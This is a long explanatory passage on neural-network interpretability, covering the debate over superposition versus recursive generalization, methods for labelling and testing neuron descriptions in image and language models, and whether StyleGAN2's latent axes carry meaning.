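*Zoom In*, published in 2020 by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, presented a circuit in InceptionV1 as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks that they misread the circuit, and that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what the 2026 essay calls recursive generalization. In recursive generalization, a neuron first detects one pattern, then extends to related patterns, and each of these can lead to further extensions. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

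The technology journalist 高 (2026) gives an example from image recognition in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. A neuron that detects rapeseed flowers might come to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to faults in its architecture, and says weak research tools made the layers look worse. Early studies found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, so better tools cannot fully explain the improvement.

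Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Small versions had one car neuron for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. In a harsher test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut one of InceptionV1's earlier layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

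The circuit in *Zoom In* connects a car feature to a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. In 2020, the researchers concluded that the network stored the car feature across these unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. But Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including the fronts of cars. The researchers had mistaken them for dog detectors because they relied on artificial images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained many more dogs than cars, so these images tended to look like dogs.

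Cammarata's objection is serious because superposition requires a way to recover each feature from the units it shares with others. In the toy model, the matrix Wᵀ does this. If no later part of the network recovers the car feature, spreading it across several neurons does not store it.

The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is a separate case. Cammarata reportedly now thinks it detects V shapes, because foxes' faces and jets of flame also activate it and round objects make its activation negative.

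### What separates the explanations

| Explanation | Which features share a neuron | What more neurons should do |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related | Reduce the sharing |
| Accident of training | Features that the random starting weights happen to favour in the same neuron | Not necessarily end the sharing |
| Recursive generalization | Features connected by a series of small extensions | Divide broad neurons into more specific ones |

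The improved InceptionV1 is good evidence against one argument for superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the original network's late layers are more polysemantic because they detect rarer things, as their toy model predicts. But the improved network learned from the same images, in which those things are just as rare, and its last layer is readable, so rarity alone cannot explain the original's polysemanticity. This does not rule out superposition in the original, since Scherlis and colleagues found that some architectures produce more polysemanticity than others.

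The ten-neuron test is weaker than it looks, because superposition does not predict that a layer with too few neurons will always mix features arbitrarily. When features are common, the toy model keeps the most important and drops the rest. When features often occur together and there is no room for both, it merges them. Early layers detect simple shapes, which are more common than the objects late layers detect. Shrinking a layer that detects rare features would be a better test, and the smallest networks in the 300-fold range come closer to that.

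It is also hard to decide which responses count as related. If dogs in a field can connect rapeseed to broccoli, a determined observer could probably connect almost anything. Annotators in the BERT study found patterns in most random directions. Recursive generalization is easier to test during training, because each new response should be close to one the neuron already has. Cammarata says that neurons grow this way wherever they have been observed. In a convincing test, judges would also look for links between responses taken from different neurons, to measure how often they find links by chance.

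*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that polysemantic structures are not random and carry over between language models with different architectures and training. Accidents of training are therefore unlikely to explain most of them. The finding also counts against Cammarata's version of superposition, in which a network could combine features in many almost equally good ways. But Elhage and colleagues had already found that how features are grouped depends on which ones occur together, so models trained on similar text might well combine the same unrelated features. Gong and colleagues also say the associations are not fully intelligible, which fits recursive generalization less well.

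Weak activations could distinguish between the two main explanations, both of which allow a neuron's strongest activations to be about one thing. The weaker ones should often be about unrelated minor features under superposition, as in the absolute-value experiment, but about related things under recursive generalization. Cammarata reports that a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and that a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. These examples support recursive generalization, but a few well-chosen neurons are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

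Evidence from neurons' outputs also supports Cammarata's view. In the toy model, a shared neuron contributes to all its features whenever it is active, and the network has to remove the unwanted contributions. But Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in a language model added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled.

### Where superposition might remain

Superposition could be common in language models even if their neurons are mostly readable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons, because the need for compression is much greater in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a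 method for splitting up a model's weights that found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Recent work in the Transformer Circuits Thread looks for superposition in the connections between features. Even if researchers identified every feature correctly, the features would still have to interact through a stream with a limited number of dimensions, so their effective connections would overlap. Some of these connections would be irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour.

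*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies to the essay more directly by measuring how many neurons a model needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, this number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Numbers this large make a whole calculation hard to follow, but they do not show that individual neurons have several jobs. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test whether they do.

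Tigges, Cammarata and their colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. To show that superposition is the cause, its defenders would need to find a feature that a network spreads across neurons with other jobs and that later neurons recover. Cammarata knows of no published example since the one in *Zoom In*.

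## How are units labelled, and how are the labels tested?

Both sides of this dispute rely on descriptions, or labels, of what neurons respond to. A label can be wrong because the neuron doesn't fire on some inputs that match it, or because the neuron fires on inputs that don't. Reading the examples that activate a neuron most strongly cannot reveal the first kind of error, and it misses much of the second because it leaves out weaker firings. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that score each label. They started with image classifiers, because people can mark exactly which part of a picture shows a dog or a lamp.

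### Matching units to parts of a picture

Most units in an image classifier scan the picture. Each applies the same weights at every position, which produces a grid of activations, or activation map, instead of a single number. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used these maps to label units automatically. They first assembled Broden, a collection of pictures in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and whole scenes. The method then has four steps:

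- Run every picture through the network and record each unit's activation at every position.
- For each unit, find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
- Enlarge the activation map to the size of the picture and mark the area above the threshold.
- Compare this area with the area that shows each concept, and label the unit with the concept that fits best.

The measure of fit is called intersection over union (IoU):

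IoU = area covered by both the unit and the concept / area covered by at least one of them

Both areas are summed over all the pictures. The score is 0 if they never overlap and 1 if they match exactly. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04.

This threshold is low. If the unit and the concept cover equally large areas, the unit passes when about 8% of its area shows the concept. For a concept that fills 0.5% of the pictures, that is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but the other 92% shows something else. Bau and colleagues display some of their clearest detectors on the project's website, and these score between about 0.09 and 0.29.

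However, scores are low partly because of the method. A unit's area is always 0.5% of all positions, so its score for a concept that covers 5% of all positions cannot exceed 0.1, even if the unit fires only on that concept. A unit that responds only to dogs' heads also scores lower for "dog" because it misses the rest of the body.

To check the labels, the researchers showed paid raters 15 pictures per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. The network was a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. The first column of results counts the units for which raters accepted a label written by a person. The last column combines the other two.

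| Layer | Units with an accepted human label | Automatic label accepted for these units | Share of all units in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 54% |

A second group of raters accepted 91% of the human labels for the same units in layer 5 and 82% in layer 1. The automatic method therefore does much worse than people in the early layers, mainly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that units detect there. A unit that detects something Broden has no word for cannot get a good label, however consistently it responds.

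Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random directions do. They randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth layer, which keeps all the information because the next layer could undo the rotation. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In the BERT study, random directions looked as readable as single units. The two results are compatible because AlexNet's units apply a nonlinear function, which gives their axes a special status, while the BERT units were elements of an output vector. Matching marked areas is also a stricter test than looking for a pattern in ten sentences.

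### Removing units from a scene classifier

Even if a label matches where a unit is active, the network may not use the unit for anything related to the label. Bau, Zhu and colleagues investigated this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using VGG-16, a larger classifier trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene. Instead of human markings, they used a second network that can recognise 1,825 concepts pixel by pixel, and they raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1%. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours.

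One of these units matched airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the training labels. Its IoU was only 0.09, but when the researchers used it alone to separate airplanes from other objects in a different collection of pictures, it was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a unit with a low IoU can still be a fairly good detector.

The researchers then set units to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could tell each kind of scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals gave these results:

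| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units therefore eliminated almost 90% of the network's advantage over guessing on ski resorts and barely affected its other abilities. The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%. These results weaken Freiesleben's argument, which relies on the small losses caused by removing single units, because several units can jointly contribute to recognising one kind of scene.

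The experiment is better evidence about the network than about the labels. Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage their removal caused, and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains are sensible labels to find, but people can make sense of many combinations. In a stricter test, someone would use only the labels to predict which classes each removal would harm, and then check. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) comes closer to this. It found that how selectively a unit responds to certain classes, along with other properties, predicts its importance to individual classes well, though selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy.

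Bau and colleagues also found that units that mattered to many classes fitted their labels better than units that mattered to only one class or none. In the same paper, they applied the method to image generators.

### Pictures made to activate a unit

Feature visualization, which needs no list of concepts, starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation, while the network's weights stay the same. *DNNBrain*, a software toolbox for comparing artificial networks with brains, used this method on AlexNet's ostrich, peacock and flamingo units and produced pictures of the right birds. But these are output units, whose meaning was known in advance. For units in the middle of a network, someone still has to interpret the picture.

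In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski and colleagues tested how well pictures help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw either artificial pictures made for a unit or ordinary photographs that activated it strongly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with the artificial pictures and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The artificial pictures helped, but less than the photographs did. This fits Cammarata's account of the supposed dog neurons, in which artificial pictures misled the researchers.

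### Labels written by a language model

For language models, there was no equivalent of Broden, and reading examples by hand takes too long. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model. They labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

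- Explain: GPT-4 receives the 20 excerpts, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most, together with the activation on each token. It writes a short description.
- Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
- Score: the researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

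Most labels scored poorly: the average was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that most of these were "not very interesting". GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels, and fell sharply when the model being labelled was larger.

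A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that it has one but GPT-4 missed it, or that the simulator failed to apply a good description. Only the first counts against the idea that neurons are readable. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improve with size but had not reached human performance.

Even a high score measures only how well a label predicts when a neuron fires, not what the firing does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "fires on full stops" would score perfectly in both cases.

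Bills and colleagues proposed a second score that does take the effect into account. They replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's predictions change. They compare this with the change that results from fixing the neuron at its average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with average activation)

A perfect simulation would change nothing and score 1, and one no better than the average would score 0. This test requires many more runs of the model, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

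### A label that misses half the firings

Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. Its label picks out 500 tokens, and the neuron really does fire on 450 of them:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label applies | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Label does not apply | 550 | 98,950 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of the label's predictions that are right, which is 450 / 500, or 90%. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers, which is 450 / 1,000, or 45%. Someone who looked up tokens that fit the label would see the neuron fire on 90% of them and find the label convincing, but the label misses 550 of the neuron's 1,000 firings.

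Other measures make the same label look very different:

| Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | "Never fires" would score 99.0% |
| Correlation, counting only on and off | 0.63 | Average for GPT-2 XL labels, using activation sizes: 0.151 |
| F1, a combined measure of precision and recall | 0.60 | A perfect label would score 1 |
| IoU | 450 / 1,050 = 0.43 | Network Dissection requires 0.04 |

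A label's score also depends on the test text. Suppose the 450 firings that the label covers are the strongest. A test that uses mainly top excerpts will contain few of the other 550. Five random passages of 65 tokens each would add about two of these missed firings on average. The label could then get a nearly perfect score, even though its recall over all text is 45%.

### Are the best labels true?

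*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured precision and recall for the labels of 300 neurons, picked at random from the roughly 1,700 (0.6% of the total) whose labels GPT-4 had scored at 0.8 or higher.

They tested each label for precision and recall. To measure precision, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that made the neuron fire and checked whether these fitted the label. They also reviewed the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

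Average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. Even for these top labels, neurons on average did not fire in more than a third of the cases where they should have, and half of their firings fell outside the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

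The labels still matched their own neurons much better than random ones. Huang and colleagues found an F1 score of 0.56 for the real pairs and 0 when they paired labels with random neurons. Their test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero as a firing, however weak. Recall might be higher for strong activations alone. That would help someone who wants to know what a neuron mainly does, but not someone who wants a description that holds on all inputs.

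GPT-4's own scores did not identify the better labels within this group (their correlation with F1 was −0.1). All 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, so this shows only that differences among high scores mean little. Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can score this high. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the test can catch the mistake only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching it is about 0.5%.

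Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on mozzarella, or on pasta. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language. This would remove the ambiguity, but fewer people could read them.

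### Does the model use the neurons that the labels pick out?

Huang and colleagues then tested whether labelled neurons affect the model's answers. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001".

They built tasks of this kind about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 80,000 of the labels. In each task, they replaced the activations of a growing share of a layer's neurons, chosen by their labels and scores, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words.

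On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons by their labels for numbers worked better than chance, but much worse than choosing them by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the relevant words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

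This last result is weak evidence against the labels. Hundreds of neurons may track years, in which case no single one can change the answer, even if its label is correct. The comparison between the three ways of choosing neurons is stronger evidence against them. Neurons that matter for a concept can be found from their activations, but choosing neurons by their labels, which are supposed to summarise those activations, mostly missed them. The activation method did have the advantage of using the words in the test itself, while GPT-4 wrote its labels without knowing what the tasks would be.

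### Better descriptions

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the research organisation Transluce improved on the method of Bills and colleagues and labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrote separate labels for positive and negative activations. For example, one neuron responds to eastern places in one direction and to the Pacific Northwest in the other, which a single list of top examples would not show.

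Their main improvement was to generate many candidate labels and keep the highest-scoring one. Scores can vary widely between candidates for the same neuron. In one case, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They also trained one model to write labels like the highest-scoring ones, and another to act as a fast simulator. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. A human expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, so labelling them all by hand, in one direction only, would take more than 27,000 hours.

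On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise the labels, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the simulator had been trained on automatic labels and might be biased towards them. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic labels scored slightly higher with both simulators, but the scores of both sets depended heavily on which simulator was used.

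The rise from 0.151 for GPT-2 XL to 0.61 for Llama does not mean that labels became four times as good, because the model under study, the texts and the simulator all changed. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), objects more generally that the simulator is itself a network that nobody fully understands, so it is hard to know whether a high score reflects a good description or the simulator's own skill at finding patterns.

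Transluce's test also concentrates on strong activations, using 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones for each neuron. Choi and colleagues accept that their labels do not represent a neuron's full behaviour. They found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and sometimes saw a model's behaviour depend on activations well below the top.

A test from the research group EleutherAI addresses this problem. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, a judge model receives a passage with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether a unit with the given description should fire on them. The passages come from all levels of the unit's activation, and in the control passages the highlighted tokens are random. A label that fits only the strongest firings would do worse on this test than on Transluce's.

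### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron has several unrelated triggers, a single description has to be vague or incomplete. *NeuronScope* splits a draft description into separate conditions, groups the similar ones, and improves each group's description over up to five rounds. It found an average of about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

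The improvement rounds raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 10 of Llama, the average rose from 0.334 to 0.390. Both the refined and unrefined versions of the method use several descriptions, so these gains do not measure the benefit of using several descriptions instead of one. The tests also covered only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. Some of the gain may come from selection, since each round keeps the best of eight candidates. Choi and colleagues found that choosing the best of 25 labels inflated their scores by about 0.04.

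A neuron with several descriptions does not always have several functions. Transluce's method labelled one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Pullman and Stillwater, often near the name of a university. *NeuronScope* gave the same neuron three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. Rolla, Missouri, is a university town, as are the other four cities, so "American university towns" might cover most of all three descriptions. The third description, if taken literally, makes the first two unnecessary, but it also predicts that the neuron fires on London and Tokyo, which the examples do not support.

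Nobody knows the correct label of a real neuron, so some researchers test their methods on artificial units whose meaning they have chosen themselves. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC that recovered the intended meaning of 88% of such units, and about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or limited the text available to it. Another system, MAIA, designs its own experiments, generating and editing images to see how a unit responds. Human judges slightly preferred its descriptions of artificial units to those written by people. These results show that the methods can find a simple meaning where one exists, but real neurons may not have one.

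### Describing the output

Other descriptions include a neuron's effect on the model's output. Researchers can compare the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream with the model's vocabulary to find which words the neuron makes more likely. They can also raise the neuron's activation artificially and see which words gain probability. A language model can then summarise these words, just as it summarises top excerpts. For example, if a neuron fires on phrases about bidding and makes words about warfare more likely, the two findings together suggest that it is about competition and conflict, though either alone would be misleading. The same approach would have revealed the name "John" in the Llama neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined.

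We shouldn't expect these descriptions to raise the usual scores, because a simulator predicts only when a neuron fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced intervention scoring, which tests a description against what happens when someone changes the unit's activation. It can account for some units that other scores leave unexplained. Such tests are still uncommon. In Feldhus and Kopf's overview of the field, ten studies use correlation with a simulator, and only three intervene on the model.

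### Testing labels on new pictures

Researchers have also returned to image classifiers with stricter tests. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to make pictures from a unit's label and check whether they activate the unit. For one unit, two labels seemed to fit the photographs that activated it most. Generated pictures of "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time, but those of "small round beards" only 26%, so the second label was probably wrong.

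In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labels from Network Dissection had an average activation rate of 45%. Labels from the best earlier method reached 58%, and those from the new method reached 86%.

The comparison favours the new method in two ways. It excludes units that do not respond much more strongly to some pictures than to others, and it discards labels that fail the activation test, the same test that produces the final score. The 86% therefore applies only to the surviving labels, not to the whole layer. The test also resembles measuring precision without recall, because it does not cover other things that activate the unit. The label "curly dense coat" could pass at 98% and still describe only a small part of what the unit responds to.

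### Statistical guarantees

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a label's score on a sample can be trusted. They compared labelling to machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human concept that fits part of a network, while training searches for a network that fits a human concept. Results about how well a trained network will do on new data therefore have counterparts for labels.

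Suppose a method picks the best label from a list of |C| candidates. With probability of at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score on the sample is within r of its true score, where for several common measures

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of examples that count towards the measure. Accuracy counts the whole sample, while IoU counts only the examples in which the neuron fires or the concept is present. The label that scores highest on the sample is at most 2r worse than the best label on the list.

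For the neuron that fires on 1,000 tokens, n for IoU is 1,050. With 1,000 candidate labels and a 95% guarantee, r is 0.07, so the true IoU would be between 0.36 and 0.50 if the tokens were an independent random sample. If n were only 100, r would be 0.23, and the winning label's IoU could be almost 0.5 lower than the best label's. Rare concepts therefore need very large samples, because a concept that appears in one picture out of 1,000 would appear in only about ten pictures out of 10,000.

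Yan and colleagues also propose a method that gives a neuron a set of possible labels instead of one. They resample the pictures 100 times, label the neuron each time, and build the set by adding labels from most to least frequent until they account for at least 95 of the 100 results. They show that the set contains the right label with a certain probability, provided that this label is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin.

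On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that uses a model trained to match images with text. CLIP-Dissect's labels included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

These guarantees let researchers work out how much of a label's success could be due to a small sample. They do not raise any scores, so the best label on a list may still be a poor one. Yan and colleagues tested them only on image models. The guarantees also apply only to inputs of the same kind as the sample. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had used only Quora questions, resampling them 100 times could have repeatedly confirmed that BERT's unit 221 is about the meaning of songs.

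## Do the axes of StyleGAN2's latent space have meanings?

Labels are easier to test in an image generator than in a classifier. If a unit is supposed to stand for trees, a researcher can raise or lower its activation and see whether trees appear or disappear. Much of this research concerns StyleGAN2, which Nvidia released in late 2019 and which was then the leading generator of realistic faces. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, have since replaced StyleGAN2 for most purposes, and findings about it may not apply to them. StyleGAN2 is still useful to study because researchers have looked for meaning in several of its internal spaces and compared the results.

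StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network makes pictures, a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and training improves both. The training photographs have no labels for hair or smiles, so if part of the generator represents hair, it developed that role without labeled examples.

### From random numbers to a face

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, describe a generator that works in four steps:

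- It draws z, a list of 512 random numbers, from a normal distribution.
- A mapping network turns z into w, another list of 512 numbers.
- For each layer of a second network, the synthesis network, a learned linear map plus a constant turns w into a set of style channels.
- The synthesis network starts from a fixed 4×4 grid and builds up the picture layer by layer. Each layer works on a stack of activation maps, or feature maps, and each style channel scales one of them.

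The scaling works through the weights. If aᵢⱼ is the weight from incoming map i to outgoing map j, and sᵢ is the style channel for map i, the layer uses

a′ᵢⱼ = sᵢ · aᵢⱼ, divided by √( Σᵢ (sᵢ · aᵢⱼ)² )

The following example leaves out a tiny constant and the sum over positions within each filter. Suppose an outgoing feature map has two incoming maps with weights 3 and 4. If both style channels are 1, the layer uses weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the first style channel changes these to 0.83 and 0.55. A style channel therefore sets how much one feature map counts relative to the others, so raising it makes the others count for less.

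Researchers have looked for meaningful axes in four spaces. The sizes below are for the version that makes pictures of 1024×1024 pixels:

| Space | Contents | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Z | The random vector z | 512 |
| W | The vector w, which is the same for every layer | 512 |
| W+ | A separate w for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S, or StyleSpace | All the style channels | 9,088 |

There is little reason to expect the axes of Z to mean anything, because the normal distribution is the same after any rotation. The layers don't give the axes of W a special role either, since each layer applies a linear map to w, and that map could undo a rotation. A penalty in training encourages steps of equal length in W to change the picture by similar amounts, but this does not tie any direction to a meaning. The axes of StyleSpace are more likely to have meanings, because each feature map passes through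 a nonlinear function separately, which gives the maps, and the channels that scale them, a privileged basis.

### Units that draw trees and doors

Researchers first looked for meanings in the feature maps of an older type of generator, the Progressive GAN. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) labelled the generator's units using the method of Network Dissection, but compared each unit with objects in the picture it helped to make. In a generator that made pictures of dining rooms, one unit matched tables of many colours and shapes with an IoU of 0.34, and 31 of the 512 units in the same layer matched tables or parts of tables.

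In a generator of living-room images, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Units that matched objects and their parts were most common in the middle layers, and units in later layers matched materials, edges and colours.

People agreed on a description for only 201 of the 512 units in one middle layer of the living-room generator. Between five and nine paid workers described the regions where each unit was most active, and agreement meant that at least half of them used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these 201 units a confident label, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. For the other five, people and the algorithm had looked at different numbers of pictures. For example, one unit's 20 strongest pictures mostly showed sofas, but across 1,000 pictures the unit was active mostly on ceilings.

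The researchers then forced sets of units on and off. They measured a set's average causal effect on a type of object:

effect = share of pixels showing the object with the units on − share with the units off

They divided this by how common the object normally was, to allow for rare objects. They chose sets of 20 units because objects tended to depend on more than one unit.

In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. But tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser, and windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects a scene must contain. Other units may also be able to draw the same object. In their 2020 paper, they found a unit in a kitchen generator whose activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture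 would contain a large window, yet the generator could draw large windows while the unit was inactive.

Removing units also revealed details that weren't visible in the original picture. In a generator of church images, the researchers switched off the 20 units that best matched trees, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been.

Switching units on gave less predictable results. Bau and colleagues forced 20 "door" units to the same high values at different places in church scenes. A door appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited the wall, and most easily where there was already a window, but no door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The change spread through the later layers in both cases, but it was weaker near trees and sky. The researchers could not say how the later layers suppress the door. The label "door" therefore holds for these units only in some surroundings,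 much as the effect of x1 in the toy network depends on x2.

### Directions that people name

A unit in W need not be the best place to look for a meaning, since any mixture of the 512 numbers also gives a direction. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, chose directions with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They computed w for a million random vectors z and found the components in about two minutes. An edit then has the form

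w′ = w + V·x

where the columns of V are the components and x is a list of slider settings. A person moves a slider, watches the picture change and types in a name for what happened.

The earlier components made the larger changes to the image. Only the first 20 or so changed the viewpoint or the overall layout. The first 100 accounted for 85% of the variation in w and nearly everything visible in a face, while the other 412 made small adjustments to shape and tone. When the researchers fixed the first eight components for a cat and randomised the rest, the cat's pose stayed roughly constant while its fur and background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead had almost no effect.

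That comparison shows that the leading components matter, but not that each has a single meaning. In the face model, the second component changed both head rotation and apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers rotated the head with fewer other changes, so the right name for a direction can depend on which layers it is applied to.

Other named directions also changed features that often occur with the named one in photographs. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, and making it a family car put it in woods or a city street. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Moving to the far "male" end of one gender direction tended to put a microphone in front of the person.

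Some edits worked only on some faces. "Wrinkles" aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and "makeup" had little or no effect on male faces. Sliders for masculinity and age worked independently, except that the model did not produce a masculine little boy. A "wrinkles" label based only on adult faces would fail on children, just as labels for BERT's units failed on a new dataset.

### Single channels

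Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, asked which of StyleGAN2's spaces has axes that each control one attribute. They generated 500,000 faces and had 40 existing classifiers rate them for attributes such as gray hair and smiling. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough to test, then trained models to predict each attribute from the numbers in a space. Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, summarise the results:

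- Disentanglement is high if each number captures at most one attribute.
- Completeness is high if a single number captures each attribute.
- Informativeness is high if the numbers predict the attributes accurately.

| Test | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary pictures | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
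| Ordinary pictures | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| A different random w for each layer | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| A different random w for each layer | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

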